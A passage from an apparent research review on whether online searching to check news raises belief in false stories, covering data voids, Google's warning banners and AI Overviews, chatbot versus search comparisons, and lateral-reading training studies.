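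Aslett and colleagues considered whether digital literacy and political views help explain why some people search in ways that return poor results. For each standard deviation higher they scored on digital literacy, people were 3.4 percentage points less likely to paste a headline or address. People whose politics matched an article's slant were somewhat more likely to see unreliable results, but the difference was not statistically significant.

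### Did the poor results cause the false beliefs?

If data voids explain the effect, searching should increase belief in false news more among people who get poor results. Study 5 appears to confirm this. Searchers were more likely than non-searchers to believe a false article when at least a tenth of their links came from unreliable sites, but not when all the links came from highly rated sites.

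Aslett and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't establish cause and effect. They randomly assigned people to search or not, but the results people saw depended on what they typed, and people who type different things may also differ in how readily they believe what they read.

A made-up example shows how misleading the comparison could be. Suppose searching raises everyone's chance of believing a false article by 10 percentage points, whatever they find. Half the participants are wary readers who would believe 25% of false articles without searching, and whose search terms bring up good results. The other half are trusting readers who would believe 45%, and who paste in headlines and get poor results. The non-searching group is an even mix of the two, so it believes 35% overall. After searching, the wary readers believe 35% and the trusting readers 55%. Comparing each with the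 non-searching group would suggest that searching had no effect on people who got good results and a 20-point effect on people who got poor ones. This is roughly the pattern in Study 5, even though the quality of the results made no difference in the example.

The data void explanation is still plausible. Elsweiler and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were less likely to answer correctly when search results favoured a wrong answer, and more likely to when results favoured the right one. It is harder to explain why the effect had barely shrunk in Study 3, when reliable sources had had months to cover the stories. Many voids may never fill because no reliable source covers the story.

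Some search results do seem to improve over a longer period. Elsweiler and colleagues had a language model write searches for the 17 false articles from Study 5, more than two years after publication, and ran them on Bing. They counted only pages that had existed when each article came out. The results had an average NewsGuard score of about 95, compared with 83 to 87 in the original data. The researchers suspect that publishers had taken down many false stories and that search engines had demoted others. However, the original participants used Google and wrote their own searches, so time may not explain all of the improvement.

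### What searching did to belief in true news

Searching raised belief in true articles as well as false ones, although the increase for true articles was not statistically significant in Studies 2 and 4. The increase in false belief alone therefore doesn't show that people became worse at telling true from false. *Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news*, a set of preregistered experiments, also found that encouraging people to search raised belief in both true and false news, whereas general scepticism would have lowered both.

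The change in discernment is the rise for true news minus the rise for false news. The last two columns below come from simple arithmetic on the average effects and are not Aslett and colleagues' results. These columns have no error bars, so small differences between studies may mean nothing.

| Study | Rise for true news | Rise for false news | Change in discernment | Break-even share of false news |
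|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 points | 5.7 points | +1.5 points | 56% |
| 2 | 2.1 points | 7.1 points | −5.0 points | 23% |
| 3 | 4.7 points | 6.6 points | −1.9 points | 42% |
| 4 | 3.0 points | 6.7 points | −3.7 points | 31% |
| 5 | 15.0 points | 10.7 points | +4.3 points | 58% |

Discernment, the ability to tell true news from false, improved slightly in the two studies that compared separate groups and declined in the three that compared people with themselves. If the comparisons between separate groups are more trustworthy, for the reason given above, searching may have had little overall effect on discernment.

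Whether it does net harm also depends on what people look up. If nearly everything they check is true, a search that makes them more trusting will mostly correct needless doubts. If nearly everything is false, it will mostly mislead them. The break-even point is the share of false news at which the two effects cancel out:

break-even share = rise for true news ÷ (rise for true news + rise for false news)

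Suppose people check 1,000 articles, of which 250 are false. Based on the Study 1 figures, searching would lead them to accept 54 more true articles and 14 more false ones. Based on the Study 2 figures, they would accept 16 more true articles and 18 more false ones, so searching would do slightly more harm than good.

This calculation counts only "rated true" verdicts, so it leaves out the improvement when a person moves from "could not determine" to a correct verdict of "false". It also gives equal weight to accepting a false article and failing to accept a true one. For a false claim about a medicine, the first mistake could be much worse, and the break-even share would then be lower.

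Aslett and colleagues note that people see far more true news than false news online. If someone checked everything they read, the share of false stories would therefore probably be below the break-even point in most of these studies. But people tend to check stories they find suspicious, and the share of false stories among those is presumably higher, though the experiments don't show by how much.

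The effect of searching on belief in true news also depended heavily on the source. Searching raised belief in true articles from low-quality sites by 8.1 to 23 points. In Studies 1 and 5, it also raised belief in true articles from mainstream outlets, but it had little or no effect on these in the other three studies. Between 65% and 80% of people who hadn't been told to search already rated the mainstream articles as true, which left less room for improvement.

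This difference makes searching look better for the articles people have most reason to check. In every study, belief rose more for true articles from low-quality sites than for false articles, by between 1 point (Study 2) and 12 points (Study 5). Someone who trusted familiar newspapers and looked up only stories from obscure sites might therefore become a little more discerning. The break-even share for such a person would be between 53% and 68%, although false stories are probably also more common on those sites. The researchers describe their split by source as exploratory, so more research is needed before recommending searching on this basis.

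### How far the findings apply

The experiments did not measure calibration, because participants chose a verdict or a point on a scale but never said how likely they thought an article was to be true. A person who moved from "could not determine" to "true" might have gone from 50% sure to 60%, or from 50% to 95%. Without those probabilities, researchers cannot compute a Brier score or tell whether searchers became more overconfident. The closest evidence is from Study 2, where people who were undecided about a false article moved to "true" more often than to "false or misleading" after searching. Aslett and colleagues suggest that searching may falsely raise confidence in such articles.

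Danaë Metaxa, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Scientific American that participants might have behaved differently if they had all been free to decide whether to search. People who search by choice may be more curious or better at searching. Aslett and colleagues found that members of the comparison groups who searched without encouragement were also more likely to believe false articles. But these people may have searched because they already found the article believable, so this finding does not fully answer the objection.

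Joel Breakstone, who develops digital literacy courses at Stanford University, pointed to the fact-checkers' disagreements. Searching had a stronger effect on articles that the fact-checkers disagreed about, so some of the results may reflect confusing articles rather than bad search results. Aslett and colleagues also tested only the false articles that would still have been labeled false if one fact-checker had changed their mind. The effect remained in the same direction, but it was no longer statistically significant in two of the four studies they report for this test, at least when they used the three-way verdict. Using fewer articles makes any effect harder to detect, but the finding is still weaker for clearly false stories than in the headline figures.

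The researchers had also preregistered their main prediction for Study 1, but they did not preregister Studies 3 to 5. They departed from the Study 1 plan by allowing for differences between articles and by recording whether a person's politics matched the article's. The planned method supported the prediction even more strongly, so these changes did not produce the result.

The choice of articles matters more when applying the findings to AI assistants. Participants checked popular political and health stories, most only a few days old, from five groups of sites, three of which were low-quality. Data voids are likely under these conditions. By contrast, a user who checks an assistant's answer about a common painkiller is searching a subject on which hospitals and regulators have published for years. In some other settings, searching has reduced belief in false claims.

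Related research is mixed. In *Online search is more likely to lead youth to validate true news* (Bouleimen, Luceri and colleagues, 2023), 183 students in Switzerland and Italy rated three true and three false news items before and after searching. The share of correct ratings rose from about 19% to 88% for true items and fell from 96% to 80% for false items. The fall was not statistically significant overall, only for one item, a claim that coconut oil works against Covid-19.

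Searching therefore made these students much more discerning, largely because the true items sounded so implausible at first. One was about prison staff who used the children's song "Baby Shark" to torture inmates. As in Aslett and colleagues' Studies 2 to 4, no group rated the items twice without searching. The students could also skip the search, and on average only 39% of those who worked on an item searched.

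Elsweiler and colleagues also ran a new experiment, in which 200 Americans searched for evidence about recent false articles. About 59% correctly identified their article as false and 31% believed it. Some participants saw a search tip, such as using their own words or reading all the results, but the tips did not significantly improve the quality of their search results. Everyone searched, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done better without searching. Neither of these projects repeats Aslett and colleagues' central comparison between people randomly assigned to search and people who were not.

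### What search engines have done about data voids

Google has introduced three kinds of notice for poor results. One tells users that the results are "changing quickly" and that reliable sources may need time to cover a new topic. Another appears when Google can't find a good match for the search. The third warned that the results might not include reliable information on the topic. It would have been the most useful to someone searching for "engineered famine", but Google announced it in 2022, after Study 5 had ended.

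Google's warning about unreliable results was very rare. In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) collected 1.4 million search terms from social media posts that urged people to look something up, and ran them all on Google in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. About 1% produced a notice of any kind, nearly always the one about poor matches. The warning about unreliable results appeared for 0.021% of searches in the first round and 0.015% in the second. A model that the researchers trained to recognise data voids found 29 to 58 times as many data voids as there were warnings.

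The warning was also inconsistent. When the researchers repeated the same searches about every four hours, an average of 3.2% of the searches that had shown a warning no longer showed it the next time. The warning never appeared when a search was restricted to a named site, even one notorious for false stories. A manipulator could therefore avoid the warning by telling people to search within a particular site.

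In the third round, the warning about unreliable results never appeared. The average quality of the results had hardly changed, so better results do not explain its disappearance. In *The Quiet Disappearance of Google's Low Quality Content Advisory Banners* (2025), Williams writes that Google made no announcement and that the reason is unknown. Google told Scientific American in 2023 that it designs its rankings to emphasise quality and that data voids are a challenge for every search provider.

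Since 2021, Google has also begun placing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above some of its links, and data voids can affect these too. In 2024, people asked Google how many rocks they should eat, and a summary drew on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. In *AI Overviews*, Google blames a data void, since almost nobody had written seriously about the question. Google says in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) that it has since limited the summaries for searches with little good information, and that they may not appear for breaking news.

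Google's AI summaries may point users to better sources than the ordinary links do. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) covered 55,393 trending searches and found that the sites cited in the summaries were more credible than the first-page results beside them. However, the cited pages did not support 11% of the claims in the summaries. Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam report in *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (2026) that the summaries sometimes support false beliefs.

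AI Overviews appeared on 13.7% of all the trending searches and 64.7% of those phrased as questions, and they appeared less often when the topic was political. Someone who pastes the headline of a new political story into Google will therefore often still see a plain list of links, much as the participants in Study 5 did.

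## Does searching help in other settings, and what does it do to confidence?

Aslett and colleagues mostly asked people to look up news stories that were a few days old. Searching has usually helped in studies where people looked up established rumours, settled facts or long-debated policy questions.

### Searches that reduced false beliefs

According to a widespread rumour in Japan, more than 20% of people on welfare are Zainichi Koreans, long-term residents who trace their roots to Korea under Japanese colonial rule. Government figures for 2015 put the share at about 1.7%. Kobayashi, Taka and Suzuki (2021), in *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?*, randomly assigned people to spend five to ten minutes searching for evidence about either this rumour or an unrelated claim about online shopping. Among the 510 who finished, 25.6% of those assigned to look up the rumour believed it, compared with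 37.9% of those assigned the shopping claim.

Nearly all of the improvement came from people who disliked South Korea, although the researchers had expected them to find support for the rumour and believe it more. In this group, about 50% of those who didn't look the rumour up believed it, compared with 26% of those who did. Among people with warmer feelings towards South Korea, roughly a quarter believed it either way.

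A second experiment, with 2,189 people, varied the goal of the search. In the comparison group, 43% believed the rumour. The figure was 36% among people who only had to find out whether it was true, 33% among those told to look for objectively accurate information, and 28% among those told to look for information that was "as agreeable as possible". Most searchers named a factual, neutral website as the most informative one they found, which may explain why even a biased goal did no harm. However, Kobayashi and colleagues note that there is no established way to make people search with a biased goal.

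Searching also made people feel slightly colder towards Koreans, by 2 to 6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers suspect that people saw a lot of hostile material before finding the correction. Because the experiments tested belief in a single false claim, they can't show whether searching made people better at telling true claims from false ones or only more sceptical.

The same limit applies to *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* (Kessler and Humprecht, 2023). In this study, about a hundred people in Switzerland each watched one of three misleading videos about Covid-19 vaccines, then searched the web for as long as they liked (17 minutes on average) while an eye tracker recorded what they read. Their average rating of the video's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9 on a five-point scale (n = 104). Only about 8% of the pages they read contained completely false claims.

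Everyone in this study searched, so the ratings might have fallen because people had time to reflect rather than because they searched. The participants also doubted the videos from the start, and 87% had been vaccinated. Searching may do less for people who find a false video convincing.

In *You Could Look it up*, a doctoral dissertation at Northwestern University, Donovan (2020) studied how people pick up false details from their reading and repeat them later. Participants read four short stories that mixed true statements with false ones, such as that Wilmington is the capital of Delaware (it is Dover). They then answered general-knowledge questions, and half the participants could search online. The first experiment included 216 adults recruited online, and the second included 96 students in a laboratory.

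| Share of answers | Experiment 1, no search | Experiment 1, search allowed | Experiment 2, no search | Experiment 2, search allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59% | 72% | 51% | 78% |
| Wrong | 19% | 16% | 19% | 16% |
| No answer | 20% | 12% | 30% | 7% |
| Repeated a false detail after reading it | 14% | 8% | 17% | 9% |

Most of the gain came from questions that people would otherwise have left blank. Excluding blanks, the share of correct answers rose from 75% to 82% in the first experiment and from 73% to 83% in the second.

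People in these experiments chose when to search, which makes the results more realistic than those of studies that require searching. They searched for 18% of the relevant questions in the first experiment and 36% in the second, and did so far more often for hard questions than for easy ones.

But students rarely searched to check an answer they already had. Donovan examined screen recordings of 500 searches from the second experiment, and in 85% of them the student gave no sign of having an answer in mind. In the 67 searches where students had already formed an answer, they changed it about half the time. They opened a web page in 9% of searches, since the Google results page usually contained what they needed. Questions like the capital of Delaware are very easy to look up, so these experiments probably show searching at its best.

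### Chatbots compared with search engines

In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,147 people in the UK to use either a search engine or one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral). Each person researched two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy). Before and after their research, participants rated their agreement with eight true and eight false statements, including some about the two topics they had not researched, as a baseline.

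Both groups became slightly better at telling true statements from false ones, especially on the topics they had researched. Among chatbot users, agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points on a seven-point scale and agreement with false ones fell by 0.18. Among search engine users, the rise was 0.08 and the fall was 0.10.

The trial found no sign that one method worked better than the other, but it doesn't rule out a small difference. Luettgau and colleagues' statistical model, which took the unresearched topics into account, estimated the difference at 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. They conclude that the two methods worked equally well, but the interval extends beyond the range they had decided in advance to treat as negligible, which was within 0.05 of zero.

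In another trial with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o either to support the user's existing beliefs or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction detectably changed people's beliefs about the true and false statements.

*A New Era of Online Search?* (Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) gave 1,526 Americans practical search tasks to complete with either ChatGPT or Google. The ChatGPT users were faster and more likely to find the correct solution, although participants said they preferred Google. The ChatGPT users also relied much less on primary web sources, so they saw less of the material that would have let them judge the answers for themselves.

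### Why searching helps in some cases and not others

*Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news* distinguishes the effect of searching from that of other ways to learn more about a story. In these experiments at New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, people judged recent news more accurately when they could read the full article instead of just the headline and opening, and when they had information about its source. Encouragement to search, by contrast, raised belief in true and false news by similar amounts, according to an earlier version of the work. If the amounts were equal, searching did not change discernment. Kevin Aslett and several of the same colleagues also ran these experiments, so the results are not an independent replication of the findings on false news.

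The age of a claim probably matters because, as Nieman Lab points out, fact-checkers are less likely to have checked an article in its first 48 hours. By contrast, the Japanese welfare rumour was already common when Kobayashi and colleagues tested it, and official statistics contradicted it. The answers to Donovan's questions had been settled for years.

Popularity is a less reliable guide. A popular rumour attracts more fact-checks but also more pages that repeat it, and the false articles that Aslett and colleagues chose were among the most popular of the day. It also does not seem to be enough for reliable outlets to cover the general subject, as the results for false Covid-19 articles showed. People need a good page that addresses the specific claim, in words they are likely to search for.

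Abayomi Baiyere and three colleagues tested the effect of evidence quality more directly by showing people evidence alongside true and false news claims. Carefully chosen evidence made people's judgements 6 to 7 percentage points more accurate, but evidence that was irrelevant or merely related to the claim could make them worse at recognising true claims. Kobayashi and colleagues saw a similar pattern when people found information themselves. Those who considered a neutral or favourable website most informative were more likely to drop the rumour than to adopt it, while those who preferred a hostile website were more likely to adopt it. Because people chose these websites themselves, their existing attitudes may explain part of the difference.

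These explanations rest mainly on comparisons between experiments that also differed in country, year and instructions. The age of the claim can't be the whole explanation, because the effect Aslett and colleagues found hardly weakened as the articles in their study aged.

### Narrow search terms

The wording of a search also affects what people find. Someone worried about mixing a painkiller with a blood pressure tablet might search for the "dangers" of the combination, while someone who expects no problem might ask whether it is "safe". *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) studied such differences in wording in 21 experiments with 9,906 people.

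They first showed that people's search terms tend to reflect what they already believe. Participants rated their views on six subjects, including caffeine, nuclear energy and crime rates, and then wrote a search term for each. Depending on the subject, 9% to 34% of the terms leaned in one direction. The correlation between a person's belief and the direction of their search term was weak, from 0.13 to 0.24. It was stronger (0.34) when people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of those people said they had meant to confirm their belief, so the bias seems to be mostly unintentional.

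Leung and Urminsky then assigned search terms at random, so any later difference in beliefs must have come from the search. People who googled "nuclear energy is good" had much more favourable views afterwards than people who googled "nuclear energy is bad". Beliefs differed in the same direction on all six subjects. To check that the wording alone wasn't responsible, they also gave people different search terms for caffeine but showed everyone the same results, and the difference disappeared.

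The effect also appeared with chatbots and in behaviour. People who read ChatGPT's answers to one-sided questions moved towards the side the question favoured, even though the answers acknowledged the other side. Among Dutch students, 52% of those who googled the benefits of caffeine chose to take home a caffeinated energy drink rather than a decaffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who googled its risks.

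Three remedies had different results:

- **Searching again:** Some participants did a second search about caffeine. Their final beliefs were still closely tied to their original ones (a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.58 after a single search). The difference between the two figures was not statistically significant, and the study had only 130 participants, so it gives no sign that a second search helped but is too small to settle the matter.
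- **Thinking about the opposite search:** Before searching, some participants considered how their beliefs might have differed if they had used the opposite term. This roughly halved the gap between people who searched for benefits and people who searched for risks, from 1.67 points to 0.87.
- **Broader results:** The researchers built a search engine that could mix in results for "caffeine health risks and benefits" without telling the user. People who saw the mixed results held more positive views of caffeine than people who saw only results for their own term. A chatbot with instructions to give balanced answers had a similar effect on beliefs about ageing and mental ability. Users found the broader answers just as useful and relevant.

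Leung and Urminsky measured the direction in which beliefs changed, not whether they became more accurate. Beliefs about whether caffeine is good for people overall are hard to score for accuracy because the question has no simple answer. The researchers also warn that broader search results could expose some users to more false material on subjects with a lot of it, such as Barack Obama's birthplace.

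A one-sided search does not always lead to one-sided results. In Kessler and Humprecht's study, about 40% of the searches that mentioned vaccination were negative, such as those about deaths or side effects. Yet 19% of the pages people read were favourable to vaccination, 10% were unfavourable, and most of the rest were neutral. The wording of a search matters most when different words lead to different pages, as in a data void.

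### What searching does to confidence

Most of this research recorded what people believed or whether they answered correctly, but not how sure they were. Better answers don't guarantee better calibration. Suppose a group of people are 60% sure of their answers and get 60% of them right. After searching, they get 72% right but are 90% sure. Their Brier score improves slightly, from 0.24 to 0.234, because the gain in accuracy outweighs the new overconfidence. But they have gone from perfect calibration to an 18-point gap between confidence and accuracy.

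The best-known evidence that searching can inflate confidence is a 2015 paper by Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil. Participants looked up explanations online, such as how a zip works, and then rated how well they could explain unrelated things without help. They gave themselves higher ratings than people who had answered the first questions without searching, even though their searches could not have taught them the answers to the later ones.

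PsyPost's *Searching the Internet inflates estimates of internal knowledge* describes the proposed explanation. People who work together often divide up what they need to know, as a plumber and an electrician do when building a house, and each keeps track of who knows what. The internet may serve as such a partner, but it is so fast and holds so much information that people lose track of which knowledge is their own. Fisher told NPR that with a search engine, "we are not forced to face our own ignorance and ask for help" (Rutsch (2015), in *Searching Online May Make You Think You're Smarter Than You Are*).

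One objection is that participants may have rated what they could explain with a search engine, whatever the instructions said. If so, they misunderstood the question but did not misjudge themselves. Another objection is that the main measure was a self-rating. Without a test of what people could explain, higher ratings show that confidence rose but not how it compared with ability. If participants had underrated themselves at first, they could even have become better calibrated.

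In later studies described in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, people who used Google were far more likely to mistake outside knowledge for their own than people who used Wikipedia. Both groups had easy access to information, so something about the experience of using a search engine seems to contribute to the effect.

*Information without knowledge* (2021) addresses the objection about self-ratings by comparing confidence with test results. In five experiments, participants studied for a quiz either by searching online or by reading the same information without searching for it. The searchers did worse on the quiz but were at least as confident that they had mastered the material. According to The Hechinger Report, the researchers confirmed that the searchers had found the same information, so poor searching doesn't explain the result. The researchers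 think people commit less to memory when they see how easily they could find it again.

In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey randomly assigned Americans to use ChatGPT, Google or no outside help on questions about crime rates and vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help and were confident in what they had learned. Google users learned about as much and were about as confident. Some extra confidence is justified when people have learned more, so this result alone doesn't suggest overconfidence.

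In the other, more worrying study, Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler watched people answer health questions with an interface that combined web search and an AI chat. People found the chat easy to use, but it often made them more confident even when their results were incorrect, according to a university notice about the research (Kilian, 2025, *Full Paper at CHIIR 2025*).

| Research | What the researchers measured | Did they measure confidence? |
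|---|---|---|
| Kobayashi and colleagues | True-or-false verdicts on one false claim | No |
| Kessler and Humprecht | Credibility of misleading videos | No |
| Donovan, experiments 1 and 2 | Correct answers to factual questions | No |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Agreement with true and false statements | No |
| Leung and Urminsky | Direction of belief | No |
| Fisher, Goddu and Keil | Self-rated ability to explain | Yes, mainly without a test of ability |
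| *Information without knowledge* | Quiz results | Yes, alongside accuracy |
| Taylor and Richey | Political knowledge | Yes, alongside accuracy |
| Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler | Results of health searches | Yes, alongside accuracy |

The quiz experiments are the clearest evidence of a gap between confidence and accuracy, but they tested what people remembered, not whether they judged a claim correctly. Someone who reads the painkiller's official leaflet may be right to feel sure that the two drugs are safe together, and still overestimate how much they now know about drug interactions. They might then trust their own judgement about the next pair of drugs without looking anything up.

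## Does training in lateral reading and source evaluation improve judgement?

Aslett and colleagues found that people who search without training can end up believing more false news. Researchers have therefore tried to teach people to check sources as professionals do, mainly by lateral reading. Most trials report gains on tests taken soon after the lessons. In a large trial with ordinary adults, however, the gains were small and were no longer detectable after two weeks.

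### Where lateral reading came from

The idea comes from Wineburg and McGrew's *Lateral Reading* (2017), a study in which ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 first-year students at Stanford University thought aloud while evaluating live websites. In one task, participants had up to five minutes each to judge pages about school bullying from two American organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the world's largest professional organisation of paediatricians, with 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians, which has an estimated 200 to 500 members, split from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Both have professional-looking websites with a logo and a motto.

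Every fact-checker judged the Academy's site more reliable. The historians often thought both were reliable, and most of the students preferred the College's. Wineburg and McGrew also scored each person's conclusions about the College from 0 (wrong) to 2 (specific and correct). The fact-checkers averaged 2, the historians 0.7 and the students 0.16.

The historians and students tended to read "vertically", staying on a site and judging it by its own contents. The fact-checkers left the site almost at once. One spent eight seconds on the College's page before googling the organisation's name. He opened its Wikipedia entry, which described the split and linked to a newspaper report and to criticism from civil rights groups. He returned to the article on bullying only after a minute and 20 seconds, and by then he knew who had published it.

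This study compared professions, so it can't show that lessons would make students perform like fact-checkers. The fact-checkers did this kind of work for a living and probably knew many of the organisations and reference sites that came up, but their method was simple enough to teach.

### Checking one unfamiliar website

In *Measuring what matters*, a study of how to test these skills, students had to imagine that they were researching global warming and had come across the website of an organisation called Friends of Science. The site has a dot-org address, refers to scientific studies and lists staff with advanced degrees. A vertical reader would weigh these features and might well trust the site.

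A lateral reader would open a new tab and search for "Friends of Science". Before clicking on anything, they would scan the results for a source they had reason to trust, a habit that Wineburg and McGrew call "click restraint". They would learn from Wikipedia or a news report that the organisation denies that humans are responsible for climate change and receives money from the fossil fuel industry. They could then return to the site with this in mind or, more sensibly, look for a better source on global warming.

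Courses in lateral reading also try to correct mistaken beliefs about what makes a site reliable. *Lateral reading* (Breakstone, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes a course of four one-hour online modules taught to 87 college students. The modules explained, for example, that a dot-org address doesn't make a site trustworthy. The students also watched screen recordings of someone checking a source.

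The main difference between lateral reading and pasting a headline into a search box is that the lateral reader searches for the publisher's name. A headline search finds pages that share the story's wording, many of which may be copies. Searching for the publisher also finds pages by its critics, because they have to use its name to write about it. The lateral reader is therefore less likely to end up in a data void, though this can still happen if the site is so new or obscure that nobody has written about it.

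Learning about a source gives the reader a starting probability that its claims are true. It doesn't settle whether a particular claim is true, since unreliable sites publish some true stories and good newspapers make mistakes. Someone who learns that a site has a poor record should have low confidence in its claims until another source supports them.

### Lessons in schools and colleges

Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021), in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, tested such lessons across an urban school district. After a training course, high school teachers taught six one-hour lessons over three months in a compulsory government course. The researchers compared 271 students in these classes with 228 in matched classes that took the usual course. The students who had the lessons became significantly better at judging the credibility of online material. Regular teachers gave the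 lessons, so the result is a reasonable guide to what other schools could achieve.

*Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) gives a clearer idea of how many students benefit. The study followed 230 first-year students on a civics course at an American public university. Four instructors each taught at least one class with lateral reading lessons (136 students) and one without (94 students). The lessons took six class sessions, plus three homework assignments. Students learned to look for reliable coverage of a claim, find its original source, investigate whoever was making it, and start again if they got stuck.

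Before and after the lessons, students rated how far they trusted four pieces of online content and explained why. A student succeeded on a problem by searching laterally and reaching the right verdict. Hardly anyone did so on the first test. The second test took place about two weeks after the last lesson:

| Problem | Success with the lessons | Success without them |
|---|---|---|
| News story that might be fake | 44% | 1% |
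| Photograph | 29% | 1% |
| Health or science article | 24% | 0% |
| Claim from a campaign or lobby group | 14% | 1% |

The difference is large, but the trained students still succeeded on only about one problem in four, and 39% of them didn't succeed on any. Those who did more of the homework did better. This could mean that practice helps, or only that diligent students do more homework and also do better on the problems.

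Students learn to look up a source more easily than they learn to judge what they find. In *Measuring what matters*, a biology teacher gave five hour-long lessons over a school year. Before the lessons, 8 of 109 students tried to find out who was behind a climate website, and afterwards 67 did. Some of these 67 still wrongly trusted the organisation because they found that it employed engineers or received money from large companies such as Exxon Mobil.

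Kohnen, Mertens and Boehm (2020), in *Can middle schoolers learn to read the web like experts?*, found the same problem in younger pupils. Lessons increased their attempts to check websites much more than their successful checks. Afterwards, the pupils left web pages more often to investigate them and were more likely to prefer the better of two sources. Few became better at judging a single deceptive website, even though they used several of the strategies they had learned. The researchers concluded that pupils also need to know how the internet works and what kinds of sources it contains.

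### Do the tests reward the lesson rather than better judgement?

One serious objection is that these tests mostly measure whether students do what their teacher has just told them to do. Brodsky and colleagues, for example, scored each answer from 0 to 4. One problem was a clinic's page recommending baking soda as a treatment for cancer. A student who rejected the page out of common sense, without looking anything up, would get 1 point, while a student who googled it and wrongly decided to trust it would get 3.

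The near-zero success rates in the classes without the lessons therefore mean that almost none of those students searched. The students may still have reached the right verdict quite often by other means, but the success rates don't count those verdicts.

However, students could not get full marks by searching alone, because they also needed the right verdict. They could not succeed by doubting everything either, because one item under the heading "Fake news" was a true report that a school district had armed its students with rocks. Students needed to express at least moderate trust in that story.

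The objection applies to other research too. Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025), in *Judging a text by its author*, combined the results of 64 controlled studies of training in source evaluation. They found that some studies gave the lowest possible score to people who reached the right conclusion without using the method they had learned. Their review also shows how much the results depend on the choice of outcome.

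### What the average of 64 studies means

The 64 studies included 17,120 people, mostly in schools and universities, and produced 246 separate estimates of how well training worked. Fendt and colleagues converted these to a common measure, Hedges' g, which is the difference between the trained and untrained groups' average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation (their typical spread). The average g was 0.42. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person does better than about 66% of untrained people, compared with 50% if training had no effect.

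| | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| **Method taught** | |
| Lateral reading | 0.55 |
| Historical thinking (reading a document as a historian would) | 0.42 |
| Sourcing (asking who wrote a text, when and why) | 0.41 |
| Comparing and combining several documents | 0.35 |
| **Outcome measured** | |
| Knowledge about sources | 0.52 |
| Search behaviour | 0.51 |
| Reasoning | 0.42 |
| Judging whether a source is credible | 0.29 |

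Lateral reading had the largest average effect, but its lead is uncertain. The difference between it and the other three methods combined (p = 0.093) was statistically significant only because Fendt and colleagues set the threshold at 10% instead of the usual 5%.

The lower half of the table shows that training changed how people searched more than how well they judged sources, which is what most people would want it to improve. The effect on judgement was still clearly above zero, so the gains aren't just an artefact of tests that reward the taught behaviour. But the improvement in judgement is likely to be closer to 0.29 than to 0.42.

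Fendt and colleagues also report a 95% prediction interval from −0.33 to 1.17, which describes how much the effect varies between studies. If a school ran a new study of the same general kind, its true effect would probably fall within that range, which runs from making people moderately worse to making them very much better. The confidence interval shows how precisely the average effect has been estimated. It is narrow, from 0.35 to 0.49, so the average effect is almost certainly positive.

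If the effects follow a bell curve, an interval of that width implies that about one in seven would be below zero. A teacher can therefore be confident that such training works on average, but not that a particular course will work. Fendt and colleagues looked for features that separate better courses from worse ones. Courses that let people use the open internet did relatively well, for example, but most of the variation remained unexplained.

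The average may also be somewhat too high, because studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published. One correction for this lowered it to 0.36. Fendt and colleagues conclude that such bias is unlikely to be a serious problem, but one of their checks gives some reason for doubt. About 51% of the results were statistically significant, compared with an estimated 16% (range 6% to 32%) of all the analyses researchers had run. A gap like this usually suggests that some unsuccessful results are missing.

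### How long the gains last

Few of the 64 studies tested people again after a delay. One study that did so found no lasting benefit. *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education* (Nygren and Efimova, 2025) analysed results from 459 pupils at a Swedish school. Some classes used the News Evaluator, a 20-minute exercise in checking news, and then discussed it with their teacher. Others played *Bad News*, a game in which players spread disinformation to learn how it works. Many pupils also had lessons on evaluating sources in subjects such as history and science.

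Three months later, neither the exercise nor the game had significantly improved the pupils' ability to judge true and false news, and the pupils didn't report using tools such as reverse image search more often. The lessons in particular subjects also had no significant lasting effect. Nygren concludes in Uppsala University's *Source criticism in school requires more than isolated interventions* (2025) that pupils need regular practice across different subjects.

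The study could easily have missed a small effect. Nygren and Efimova had planned for 1,000 pupils, enough to detect an effect of about 0.33, but fewer than 500 completed both tests with usable answers. The school assigned whole classes to activities, and the researchers could not fully control the randomisation. Still, the News Evaluator had produced an effect of 0.65 in an earlier study that tested pupils soon afterwards. If most of that effect had lasted, this study would probably have found it.

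Shorter interventions show a similar decline. According to *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family*, the effect of one digital literacy intervention fell from 0.20 to 0.08 in the United States and from 0.13 to 0.05 in India. But *Debunking “Fake News” on Social Media* (Berger, Kerkhof and colleagues, 2023) found that people who had received brief media literacy training were still better at telling false from correct information two weeks later.

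A single short lesson may therefore not be enough to produce a long-term boost.

### Source-focused and claim-focused training in Germany

Most of this research took place in classrooms, where people have to attend and often expect a test. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (*Psychological Science*, July 2026) is more informative about the general public. The researchers randomly assigned a nationally representative sample of 2,666 German adults to one of two kinds of training or to a control group.

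One group learned to use lateral reading to tell trustworthy news outlets from untrustworthy ones. The other learned a strategy for searching online to assess a particular claim. For example, if people read on an unfamiliar site that the council planned to ban gas cookers, those in the first group would look up the site, while those in the second would look up the plan.

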